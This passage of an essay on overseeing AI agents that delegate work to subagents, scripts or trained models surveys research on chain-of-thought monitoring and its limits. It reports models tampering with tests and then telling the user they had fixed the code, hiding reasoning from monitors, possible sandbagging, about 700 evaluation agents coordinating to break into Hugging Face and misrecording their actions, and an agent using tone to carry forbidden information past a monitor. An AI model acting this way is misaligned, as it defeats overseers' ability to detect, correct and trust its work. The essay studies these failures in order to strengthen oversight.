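- They set problems that have only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires a certain theorem. The monitor has to find signs that the model used one of them.
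- They choose tasks where a fact about the outcome settles the matter. If no honest program can pass a set of tests and the model's program passes, the model must have tampered with something.

They score each monitor by multiplying two rates:

score = true positive rate × true negative rate.

The true positive rate is how often the monitor flags cases that have the property, and the true negative rate is how often it lets cases without the property pass. A monitor that guesses by coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0. The score doesn't depend on how common misbehaviour is, so the team could compare a model that often cheats with one that rarely does.

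Monitors that read only the chain of thought clearly beat monitors that read only actions, at every level of reasoning effort. Monitors that read everything generally did best. Longer chains of thought were easier to monitor, and monitorability was "generally quite low" when the monitor saw only actions or very short chains of thought. Extra thinking time also helped monitors more when they could read the reasoning, so a company can't easily make up for missing reasoning by running a more thorough monitor.

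Guan and colleagues treat the action-only monitor as a guide to what monitors would have left if models stopped reasoning in text. That monitor could read every tool call and output, so it overstates what is left after delegation if a monitor has only the parent's side of the handoff. Such a monitor sees neither the delegate's reasoning nor its tool calls.

The evaluations don't directly test for substitutes, but the impossible programming tasks come close. One model considered interfering with how its program measured time, then wrote that this was "arguably cheating", a statement any monitor could use as evidence. In another run, the model tampered with the tests, wrote nothing incriminating, and told the user it had made the fix.

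A model can also lean towards an option for a reason that it never writes down. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, gave open models difficult medical cases, with and without a detail such as the patient's sex. Let *p*₁ be the share of correct diagnoses with the detail and *p*₀ the share without it. The detail must then have influenced at least

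(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

of the correct diagnoses that the model made when it had the detail. If the shares were 50% and 40%, for example, that would be a fifth of them. The researchers looked separately at cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without written reasoning, so the chain of thought could not be a story made up afterwards to justify an answer the model already had. Even there, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers, and a clinical detail at least 24%. The chains of thought almost never mentioned either as an influence.

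This supports the earlier caution that a hard task forces only some of a model's reasoning into the text. For example, the model might write out its reasoning about the laboratory values but take the patient's age into account in a single unwritten step. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to become reliable only when a model has to spend many consecutive steps on what the monitor is meant to detect.

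An agent that set out to provoke viewers without triggering the filter would probably need such a series of steps. An agent comparing a dozen ranking rules might prefer the one that promotes quarrelsome threads, and could write in its reasoning only that long threads predict watch time. Monitors are therefore more likely to catch a substitute that an agent plans than one it arrives at without planning.

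### Newer models write less down

Guan and colleagues tested models from 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI published results from an extended version of the same suite, comparing GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. For most lengths of reasoning, a monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol, as did a monitor that read everything. The monitor that read only actions did better on Astra, although in this suite it still generally did much worse than monitors that could read the reasoning.

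Most of the decline comes from how little Astra writes. Its chains of thought are shorter than Sol's, and more of them are empty or nearly empty. Most of the gap closed where Astra wrote as much as Sol. The gap remained in some tests because a change the testers made shifted Astra's answers, while its chain of thought contained a different reason that appeared unrelated to the change.

On the impossible programming tasks, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, while Sol was more explicit about getting around the constraint. OpenAI does not think this is necessarily deliberate. But it makes substitutes harder for a monitor to find, since the text can describe the workaround in innocent terms.

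The better results from actions alone are partly real, because Astra's final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. In another test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, but Astra hid them less well.

OpenAI's testers also told Astra to hide what it was doing. Monitors that read only the reasoning then missed much more than they had with Sol. A monitor that was built for one of the sabotage tests and could also read the actions still caught nearly every case. OpenAI thinks it probably couldn't reliably catch deliberate underperformance. A wrong answer looks the same whether a model didn't know the right one or withheld it. Similarly, a ranking rule that starts quarrels looks the same whether or not anyone intended that effect.

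Astra has much more control over its chain of thought than earlier models. Testers gave models instructions for writing their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the chain of thought was about a thousand tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not cause this by grading the reasoning directly, and is still looking for the cause.

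The November study by Pachocki's team linked better pretraining and some architecture changes to reasoning without writing, which suggests that the decline is not limited to one model. The team measured pretraining quality by perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of ordinary text. Developers work hard to lower perplexity because better prediction generally makes a model more capable. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without writing, and wants every leading company to publish its own figures. If the link holds, ordinary progress will make chains of thought less informative.

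The effect of reinforcement learning is less settled. Guan and colleagues found no material loss of monitorability over two of OpenAI's large training runs, but with Astra, control over the chain of thought increased as reinforcement learning continued.

Training on the reasoning itself seems to do more obvious damage. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small experimental run of this kind. During the run, the share of reward hacks (ways of scoring well without doing the task properly) that the model's reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the thoughts were not visible, that share stayed about the same.

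Some of the loss may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) reports that further training improved monitorability in three test models whose chains of thought had become less informative. But nobody has shown this for a model like Astra.

All this weakens the case against delegation, but it also leaves the overseer worse off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor catches 90% of substitutes when it can read an agent's reasoning and 60% when it can't. Delegation could then lower the detection rate by up to 30 percentage points. If agents come to write so little that reading their reasoning raises the rate only to 65%, delegation could lower it by at most five points, but the monitor would catch fewer substitutes even without delegation.

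Astra still could not hide long reasoning. OpenAI gave it programming work along with a secret mathematics problem to solve without a monitor noticing. Astra needed at least a thousand tokens to solve each problem, and whenever it solved one, a monitor that read everything noticed. OpenAI concludes that the danger may be largely limited to misconduct that requires no written reasoning.

Delegation could widen that limit, because an agent can have a program carry out steps that it would otherwise have to write out. OpenAI's testers allowed for this by having their monitor check Astra's tool calls as well, in case the model did its calculations there.

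### Where the consideration goes

A subagent writes about its options in its own log, so delegation hides them from overseers only if nobody reads that log. Companies choose whether to read it. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool-using work inside the company, including training and evaluation runs, and has extended a similar system to customers' use. If an agent in such a system starts a subagent that uses tools, the system monitors the subagent's reasoning too.

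An accident has shown how much investigators can recover from logs like these. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in the break-in. No parent agent had started them as subagents, but they gave each other work. One coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those sent while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents that investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator.

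OpenAI let three outside researchers study what had happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, had about 1,300 transcripts with the full chains of thought, along with more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files. By matching messages to the reasoning of the agents that wrote and read them, they could reconstruct who had asked whom for what. They could also establish several things about motive:

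- The agents seem to have wanted mainly to find out how the evaluation scored them. Stealing the answers mattered less.
- They recognised that the break-in was outside their assigned task.
- They joined anyway because they expected it to help the group, and they were generally inclined to help other agents.

A record of requests and results might have shown that the agents broke in, but it would have been a poor guide to why.

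The events under investigation ended on 13 July, and the researchers first arrived at OpenAI on the evening of 29 July. They began with about 285 transcripts and received a much fuller set of 1,196 only on their third visit, in mid-August. Reading logs two weeks later can help explain a decision, but it is too late to prevent it. To catch a substitute in time, a monitor has to read the reasoning before the agent acts.

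Wijk and colleagues also had an incomplete record, which they estimate covered a little over 90% of the relevant activity. At least 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had deliberately misrecorded, although every case the researchers found was small and easy to spot. The agents showed no sign of trying to alter their chains of thought. They seem to have assumed that their grader would not read them, so the reasoning may have been more trustworthy than the rest of the record.

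Nobody could have read all the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers gave most of the reading to AI agents, which often ran subagents of their own. Over six days, the agents used about $400,000 worth of computing and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whatever agent they were reading about. In one case, an analysis failed to make clear that the conduct it described was malicious and deceptive.

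Wijk and colleagues had therefore delegated a search themselves. They could check only some of the agents' reports against the transcripts, and they could not rule out that the agents had misled them on purpose. Their experience suggests that when subagents do the searching, overseers may struggle to read all the reasoning even when they have access to it.

A script is different because it doesn't produce a second log of reasoning. The parent agent may write at length about how to design the search, but once the script is running, nothing in the system weighs the reasons for or against a rule. The same is true of training.

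Some of the reasoning may still appear in the agent's trace after the search returns its result. An agent that receives a rule favouring quick replies from strangers might reason about why such replies correlate with longer viewing, and a monitor could read that reasoning. But the agent can use the rule without explaining it, and has little reason to look for an explanation if the rule scores well.

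### What the request and the result give away

An agent can be vague in its chain of thought about what it is looking for, but a script needs an exact objective. An overseer who reads the video site's script learns that it maximises predicted watch time and that its only safeguard against outrage is a filter on labels. That is more than the overseer would learn from most chains of thought. The overseer can see the gap in the company's protection before the search begins, but not what the search will find that gets past the filter.

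A request in words can leave much more open. An agent with nothing to hide might ask a subagent to find whatever keeps people watching, but so might an agent that expects the answer to be outrage and doesn't want to say so.

People who delegate to machines do take advantage of such vagueness. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in the journal *Nature*, ran 13 studies with more than 8,000 people. In the basic experiment, participants watched rolls of a die and earned more money the higher the numbers they reported, so they could gain by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine do it, and instructed the machine in one of three ways:

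- They wrote rules that fixed which number the machine should report for each roll.
- They chose the examples that the machine would learn from, which came from more or less honest reporters.
- They set a goal on a dial that ran from maximum accuracy to maximum profit.

About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, about 75% when they wrote rules, and only 12% to 16% when they set a goal.

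Participants who cheated by writing rules had to specify that a two should be reported as a six, so anyone who read the rules could see the lie. Those who cheated by setting a goal only had to turn a dial towards profit, which someone who had not thought about lying might also do. Köbis and colleagues suggest that this makes cheating morally easier, because people can benefit from a lie without asking for one.

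The explanation may not apply to AI agents. These experiments give no evidence that an agent would write a vague brief to spare its conscience. The participants also knew exactly which lie would pay, whereas the agent at the video site may have no idea what its delegate will find. The point about the record still applies, because a reader can learn more from a rule than from a goal, whoever wrote it and for whatever reason.

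When participants gave instructions in ordinary language, large language models were also far more likely than human assistants to carry out fully dishonest ones. In an organisation of people, an improper request may come to light because somebody refuses it or complains. Overseers can rely on this less when the delegate is a language model.

Overseers can detect some bad results without any record of the search. OpenAI expects that a monitor would be able to flag many highly destructive actions from the actions alone. Substitutes are harder to detect because any substitute that comes back has already passed the video site's filter, so a second check of the same kind would find nothing wrong. The company needs a different kind of check, such as looking at which videos the rule would have promoted last month.

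### How often an alarm would be right

Delegation alone doesn't show that an agent is hiding something. Agents start subagents to keep their context from filling up, and they write scripts because testing thousands of settings by hand is impractical. They often train models because that is the whole task they were given.

Since nearly all handoffs are ordinary engineering, even a good monitor would raise mostly false alarms. As an invented example, suppose that 1 handoff in 10,000 hides a substitute, so a million handoffs contain 100. One monitor has access only to the request and the result, while another also has access to a trace of the search.

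| | Request and result only | With a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Share of substitutes caught | 80% | 90% |
| Share of ordinary handoffs flagged by mistake | 1% | 0.1% |
| Substitutes caught, out of 100 | 80 | 90 |
| False alarms, out of 999,900 ordinary handoffs | about 10,000 | about 1,000 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 0.8% | 8% |

The company's staff would work through about 125 false alarms for every substitute they found without a trace, and about 11 with one. In this example, almost all of the improvement comes from the lower rate of false alarms, because the trace lets staff rule out innocent cases quickly. If the trace had raised the catch rate to 90% but left the false alarm rate at 1%, the share of alarms that were right would have risen only from 0.8% to 0.9%.

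The difference would barely show in the score that Guan and colleagues use. The two monitors would get 0.79 and 0.90, because the score is designed not to depend on how rare the misbehaviour is. That makes it suitable for comparing models, but a company deciding how many people it needs to review alarms also has to know the base rate.

A company can raise the base rate by monitoring only handoffs where the goal conflicts with something it has forbidden, as watch time does with the ban on outrage. If 1 in 100 of these handoffs involved a hidden substitute, about 45% of alarms would be correct without the reasoning trace and about 90% with it. A monitor with access to only requests and results would then be worth having, but it would mostly waste people's time on handoffs without such a conflict.

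### Subagents, scripts and trained models

When subagents reason in text, delegation hides the search from a monitor that reads only the parent's log, but largely not from one that reads every log as the agents write. A company that monitors its main agents but not their subagents has created this blind spot itself, and can remove it by reading the subagents' logs too. The case that delegation hides the search is much stronger when the subagent belongs to another company that won't share its logs, or when the agents exchange internal states instead of words.

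When an agent delegates the search to a script, how much is hidden depends on whether the agent is looking for a substitute. An agent that wanted a rule that provokes viewers would have to choose the signals and write the objective. A monitor could read both, along with any reasoning behind them, so delegation would hide fairly little. If the agent has no such aim, the objective is just watch time and the script finds the substitute by accident. No text then connects the winning rule with outrage, so the claim that delegation makes the search harder to see holds. Such accidents are probably a greater risk to the video site than deliberate attempts.

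The claim that delegation makes the search harder to see is strongest when the delegated work produces a trained model, because an overseer cannot read the model. Someone who reads a ranking rule and sees that it favours replies from strangers may wonder why. They could not see that preference by inspecting a ranking model, so the company would have to suspect a problem before it knew what to test for.

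## What overseers can ask for in place of the missing trace

Overseers who can't follow a delegated search can ask for better records of it, set terms before it starts, insist on approving the method or the result, or restrict the delegate to strategies people have already permitted. Each remedy has drawbacks, and some are hard to apply to trained models.

### Records of the search

*Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues for the UK's AI Security Institute, recommends that developers keep logs good enough to reproduce and investigate worrying behaviour. The report examines how people audit AI systems, monitor them and investigate incidents. It draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profit organisations and universities, and describes more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. In a personal comment on the report, Taylor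 lists logging, reproducibility and incident response among the neglected areas of oversight. By December, a follow-up by Taylor and colleagues had found that many of the properties that make agents monitorable were weakening, some faster than expected.

A company can meet the reproducibility standard for a script by keeping whatever it needs to rerun the search, but for a subagent it has to keep the log itself. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the agent's tools as what investigators need. Among other causes, investigators look for a request that the agent misunderstood. After a delegation, they could establish this only by comparing the parent's brief with the subagent's reasoning.

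Many systems don't record enough for that comparison. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports that records often omit handoffs between agents or represent them poorly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging reasoning traces that include rejected plans, and makes whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping the records coherent.

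Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, describe a tool from the AI Security Institute that puts the activity of a main agent and its subagents on a single timeline, with each entry linked to its source in the transcript. They tried it on a run in which Claude Opus 4.7 had to research a machine-learning problem and write a paper. The main agent started subagents 79 times. Delegated work accounted for 89% of the run's roughly 13 million tokens, so an overseer with only the main agent's log would have had about a ninth of the text.

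The timeline also has gaps. Its built-in labels for subagents describe what the main agent asked them to do, which may differ from what they did. Pilditch and colleagues also traced shared files and found 922 cases in which one session read something another had written, 346 of them between two subagents. They could not establish the purpose of 558 of the 922. Even where the purpose was clear, the record showed only that a subagent had opened a file, not that it had used the contents.

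People can't read 13 million tokens for every run, so language models do much of the labelling. In this run, a model labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times, and all five labels agreed for about 82% of them. Pilditch and colleagues warn that agreement doesn't make a label correct. Only two outputs received the label for forming hypotheses. The agent might have done little of it, or the labelling might have missed it when it happened alongside something else.

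If the video site's agent had built its ranking rule from several subagents' findings, a joined record would show a reviewer where it combined them. The reviewer might still have to work out the connection with anger without help.

### The candidates a search rejects

A script can easily save everything. Ten million ranking rules, each with thirty weights and a score, take up about 1.2 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Deciding which rules people should look at is harder. If ten of the ten million rules are substitutes for promoting outrage, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of including even one.

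Rules close to what the filter blocks are more informative. The script could score the forbidden rules without returning them, and keep the results. Suppose the best forbidden rule would raise watch time by 6%, the winning rule by 5.8%, and almost every other permitted rule by less than 2% (the numbers are invented). A reviewer would then have good reason to ask whether the winner works the same way as the forbidden rule.

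Closeness has to be measured by what the rules do. A rule that favours quick replies from strangers shares no signal with one that counts angry reactions, so their formulas look unrelated even if they promote the same videos. The company could apply the winning rule and the forbidden one to the same 1,000 viewers and compare the top 100 videos each rule picks for each viewer. If the two lists usually share 80 videos, while most permitted rules share only 20 with the forbidden one, the winner is unusually close to the forbidden rule. At eight bytes per video, storing these lists would take 8 terabytes for all ten million rules but only 8 gigabytes for the 10,000 with the highest scores.

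The company should keep these records away from its agents. In Vaid's experiments, some agents copied a cheat from a shared record even when it was labelled "rejected", and a list of high-scoring rules close to a ban could have the same effect.

Training leaves no list of rejected rules, but the company can make the same comparison with saved checkpoints. If an early version of the ranking model shares 20 of its top 100 videos with the forbidden rule and a later one shares 70, training has moved the model towards outrage. The comparison shows roughly when this happened, but not which weights are responsible or why they changed.

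Detailed logs have drawbacks besides storage and reading time. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that logs of user data raise privacy concerns, and that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information even after a company has replaced the names. The video site would keep lists of what particular people might watch.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that systems should not log as much as possible, partly because a complete trace can still be unintelligible to users or unavailable to the people affected. It distinguishes a trace, which records an event, from accountability evidence, which connects the event to a responsible actor and to a procedure that can change its consequences. If nobody at the video site has the authority to withdraw a profitable ranking rule, a perfect record of how the script found the rule will not protect viewers.

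### The terms of the handoff

An overseer can also set the terms of a search before it begins. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from three US agencies, recommends that instructions clearly state an agent's task and any restrictions on it. Clear instructions matter most for subagents, whose briefs can be vague.

The written objective should include the purpose of each block as well as its wording. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise their operator's explicit or implicit policies. A reviewer who finds that the video site's winning rule promotes quarrels may struggle to show that it violates any policy if the only written one is the filter. If the company has also written down why the filter exists, the reviewer can point to that purpose as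 the policy the rule undermines.

Restrictions also need to reach every delegate. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent should never pass on all its permissions, only those that the subtask needs. Blocks should accumulate instead, so that a delegate inherits every block on its parent and may receive more. If *P* stands for an agent's permissions and *B* for the blocks on it, then

*P*(delegate) ⊆ *P*(parent) and *B*(delegate) ⊇ *B*(parent).

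Software can enforce the limit on permissions and attach the text of each block to every brief, so the parent can't leave it out. For a script, the company has to turn each block into a test or a limit on access. Tomašev and colleagues suggest permissions as narrow as reading certain rows of a dataset, so the company could withhold all data on replies. A script or a trained model might still find other signals that pick out the same videos.

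Subagents may also pass on a bad request because it breaks no firm rule. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organisations, where it means the range of orders that people carry out without thinking about them. A small misunderstanding can pass down a long chain of agents if each one has a wide zone of indifference. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question ambiguous requests or ask a person to check them, which would slow the work down.

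One can estimate how much is lost by limiting the search. Suppose the scores of ranking rules follow a bell curve, one rule in a million is a substitute, and a script tests rules at random.

| Rules tested | Expected score of the best rule, in standard deviations above average | Chance of testing at least one substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 4.4 | 10% |
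| Ten million | 5.3 | Over 99.99% |

Under these assumptions, cutting the search from ten million rules to 10,000 gives up about a quarter of the gain but nearly eliminates the chance of testing a substitute. This is a good tradeoff for a search without insight. It is much worse if the agent has chosen signals that make one rule in a thousand a substitute, because 10,000 tests would then include about ten substitutes.

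The limit has to count tests rather than time, because a fast program can try millions of candidates in the 100 seconds that AlphaEvolve's search programs often had. It also has to cover all the delegates together, or an agent could start a thousand scripts with 10,000 tests each. For subagents, a company can limit tokens or tool calls, though neither corresponds closely to the number of options considered. A limit on training steps is even less useful, because a model that stops training early may just be worse at everything.

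### Checking the outcome or the process

Tomašev and colleagues consider process-level monitoring essential for long tasks, tasks with serious consequences, and tasks where it matters how the delegate does the work. The ban on outrage limits how the delegate may raise watch time. The same rise could come from better videos, which the company would accept, so the company can't tell from watch time whether the delegate kept to the terms.

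Tomašev and colleagues also propose "contract-first decomposition", under which an agent delegates a task only if somebody can verify the outcome precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, expensive or complicated to verify, the agent splits the task into smaller parts until each part matches an available check, such as a formal proof or an automated test. For short, routine tasks with little at stake, they would skip such procedures, which could cost more than the task is worth.

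Splitting the video site's task would help with some of it. One program can check the estimate of watch time against past data, and another can confirm that the script applied the filter. But somebody still has to judge whether the promoted videos are outrageous, and splitting the task doesn't make that judgement objective. Applying the principle at least shows, before anyone delegates the job, which part has no automatic check.

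When the delegate belongs to another company, it may refuse to show how it works. Tomašev and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data. A supplier could use one to prove that it ran the agreed search with the filter switched on. The proof would not catch rules that promoted outrage but passed the filter, because letting them through is part of the agreed computation.

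### What an overseer needs to know

If the company requires a person to approve the winning rule before it goes live, that person may not know enough to judge it. Christiano called this the informed oversight problem. Overseers can properly reward or approve an agent's work only if they know everything relevant that the agent knows. Plagiarism is a standard example. Even an overseer more capable than the agent can miss a copied story, because the agent needs to know only one obscure book, while the overseer may have to search every book to rule out copying.

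*Towards formalizing universality* (Christiano, 2019) takes a step towards defining a sufficiently informed overseer. Roughly, an overseer who can examine a computation should end up with beliefs at least as good as any that one could reasonably attribute to the computation. The overseer would then learn nothing new from being told what the computation "believed". The standard depends heavily on which attributions of belief count as reasonable, and nobody has shown that people, even with help from AI systems, can meet it for large trained models.

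The standard fits some delegates better than others. If a subagent has noticed that the busiest threads are quarrels, it knows something its overseer doesn't, and its log may show it. A trained ranking model may contain numbers that in effect detect anger, but nobody can tell this just by reading them. One can reasonably say that the script believes its winning rule raises watch time, but not that it believes anything about why. An overseer could know everything the script "knows" and still approve the rule. The missing fact is in the viewing data, and the overseer would have to find it without the script's help.

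### Approving the method

An overseer can approve the plan for a search instead of its result. At the video site, a reviewer would check the proposed signals, the objective and the number of tests before the script ran. If the signals included reply speed and who was replying, the reviewer could ask what kinds of video get fast replies from strangers. That question requires only ordinary knowledge of the internet, but in the finished rule those signals might be hard to spot among thirty weights.

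Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply a similar idea to the training of agents. Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches an agent to choose the action at step *i* that leads to the largest total reward,

*r*ᵢ + γ*r*ᵢ₊₁ + γ²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + …,

where each *r* is the reward at a step and γ discounts rewards that arrive later. An action can therefore pay off by preparing for something the overseer would never have allowed. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes the later rewards and replaces them with an overseer's judgement. The agent learns to maximise

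*r*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ,

where *a*ᵢ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later on. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but the foresight has to come from the overseer.

In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash reviewed invented loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. It then accepted or rejected the applicant after reading only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that the correct decision agreed with the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and always agreed with nationality, which meant an agent could score higher by using nationality.

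With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent scored higher than it could have without using nationality. The monitor detected almost none of this, and its average penalty fell below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. The agent had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others, and to base its decisions on the tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the agent's performance dropped sharply. The agent trained with MONA received the same rewards for each step, but success in the second step did not count towards the first. It scored close to the maximum possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance. Both results held over five training runs.

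The agent may have used tone as a substitute for a blocked strategy, but it also conveyed nationality through tone in an experiment where the researchers accidentally rewarded it for mentioning nationality. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training. So the experiment supports MONA's effect on multi-step plans, but it doesn't show that the penalty caused the agent to look for a way around it.

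In a variation, Farquhar and colleagues tried to automate the approval. A fixed copy of a model made the loan decision from each rewritten application, and they used the quality of that decision as the approval score. The agent learned to influence the fixed model through tone, and nationality affected the decisions again. The researchers conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on how it turns out. At the video site, reviewers would have to judge a search plan before seeing how much watch time it gained. If the company trained its agents on approvals that tracked past gains, the agents could learn to propose the searches most likely to find outrage.

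MONA applies most naturally to the agent that delegates, or to a subagent. But running a script can be a single step for that agent, however many rules the script tests, and MONA doesn't address bad results that take only one step. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step no larger than overseers can evaluate accurately. For a script that works in rounds, this could mean pausing after each round so that someone can examine the leading rules. A company could also train its ranking model on people's approval of individual recommendations instead of on watch time, though collecting enough approvals would be expensive.

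A more basic drawback is that an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn good strategies that nobody would approve in advance. One example is a move that the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016, which experts took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, for which they would first increase monitoring. They developed it for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate.

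### When inspecting the product is enough

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that people could get the benefits of very capable AI from a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. Overseers would not need to understand the algorithm inside a service, provided that people control what it receives, what task it performs and how others use its output. For example, someone who needs a translation doesn't need all the knowledge built into the translation system, and can have another translator check the text.

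According to UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the experts interviewed for *Loss of Oversight* disagreed on the closely related question of whether monitoring actions and adding safeguards, such as blocking or reversing suspicious actions, would be enough to prevent harm. Drexler's argument seems right for some products and wrong for others.

Inspecting the product is enough when the property that matters belongs to the product itself and can be checked reliably. If a proof checker accepts a mathematical proof, or a sofa provably fits around a corner, nobody needs to see the failed attempts. Inspection is also reasonable when mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, as with a draft email.

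Computer code is harder to check. Tomašev and colleagues cite code generation as work that a delegator can verify directly, but the fast kernels from Sakana's search passed their tests because the tests were flawed. Inspection is least adequate for a trained model that will meet untested conditions. For example, the agent that had learned to seek red objects would pass every inspection in a maze where only the doors were red.

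The company can read a ranking rule's formula, but it cares about the rule's effect on viewers, so it has to inspect the videos the rule promotes. Suppose people would call 5% of the videos promoted by the old rule outrageous, and 10% of those promoted by the new one. Rating 500 videos from each rule would usually be enough to detect the difference, and would take about 17 hours at a minute per video. If the share had risen only to 6%, the company would need to rate more than 9,000 videos from each rule for equally strong evidence, which would take over 300 hours.

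An average can also hide a serious effect on a minority. If the outrageous share stayed at 5% for most viewers but rose to 25% for one in twenty, the overall figure would be 6%. The reviewers should therefore also compare groups of viewers. Their review works equally well for a rule from a subagent, a rule from a script and a trained ranking model, because they rate the videos and don't need to understand what chose them.

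Drexler's approach can work fairly well for the video site, mainly because the site already knows it is worried about outrage. But if a rule raised watch time by keeping people up at night, the same reviewers could rate every video harmless. Someone approving the method might have noticed that its signals included the hour of viewing and considered the effect on sleep.

### Permitting strategies instead of forbidding them

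To address the problem of substitutes, Yudkowsky suggests in the Arbital article that an AI should operate within "conservative categories" of strategies that people have actively permitted, instead of doing anything they have not forbidden. He applies this to the ways an AI may fulfil its goal and the means it uses. Computer security relies on the same principle. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that developers limit agents' network access to listed addresses where possible.

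Prohibitions and allow-lists differ most when the agent gets better at thinking of options. Let Π be the set of strategies the agent can conceive of, *B* the strategies a list of prohibitions forbids, and *W* the strategies an allow-list permits. Under the prohibitions, the agent may use anything in Π that is not in *B*, so as Π grows, every new strategy is allowed unless someone has already described it in *B*. Under the allow-list, the agent may use only strategies in *W*, so a new strategy remains forbidden until someone adds it.

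If people define a prohibition too narrowly, a harmful strategy gets through, whereas too narrow a permission rules out a harmless strategy, and somebody will probably complain. The remaining danger is a permission that is too broad, such as "use any data about how viewers respond".

An allow-list might name the tools and data a subagent may use and the kinds of change it may propose. Software can enforce the list of tools, but descriptions of permitted changes are open to interpretation. For a script, the company can list the permitted signals, but the script might still combine harmless signals into a rule that promotes outrage.

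The strictest version would permit only complete rules that people had reviewed. If the company reviewed 1,000 rules and they scored like a random sample, the earlier estimates suggest that the best one would achieve about 60% of the gain from testing ten million. That figure doesn't account for the work of reviewing, which could be substantial if each review meant rating hundreds of videos. The company would also have to repeat some of the work as its videos and audience changed.

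Nobody can write an allow-list for the weights of a trained ranking model, but the company could restrict the model's inputs, require it to use a formula simple enough to read, or let it choose only among videos that people had cleared. The last option would work even if the model had learned to promote videos that provoke outrage, but people could clear only a small share of a large site's videos. If the company used another model to clear the rest, it would have to trust that model instead.

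An allow-list removes much of the reason for delegating a search, since the company wanted the script to find something its staff had not thought of. A compromise is to let the script search more widely but return anything outside the list as a proposal. The script would then submit the rule that favours quick replies from strangers as a request to permit two new signals. Before any viewer saw the new ranking, someone would have to decide whether the company wants to promote videos because strangers reply to them quickly.
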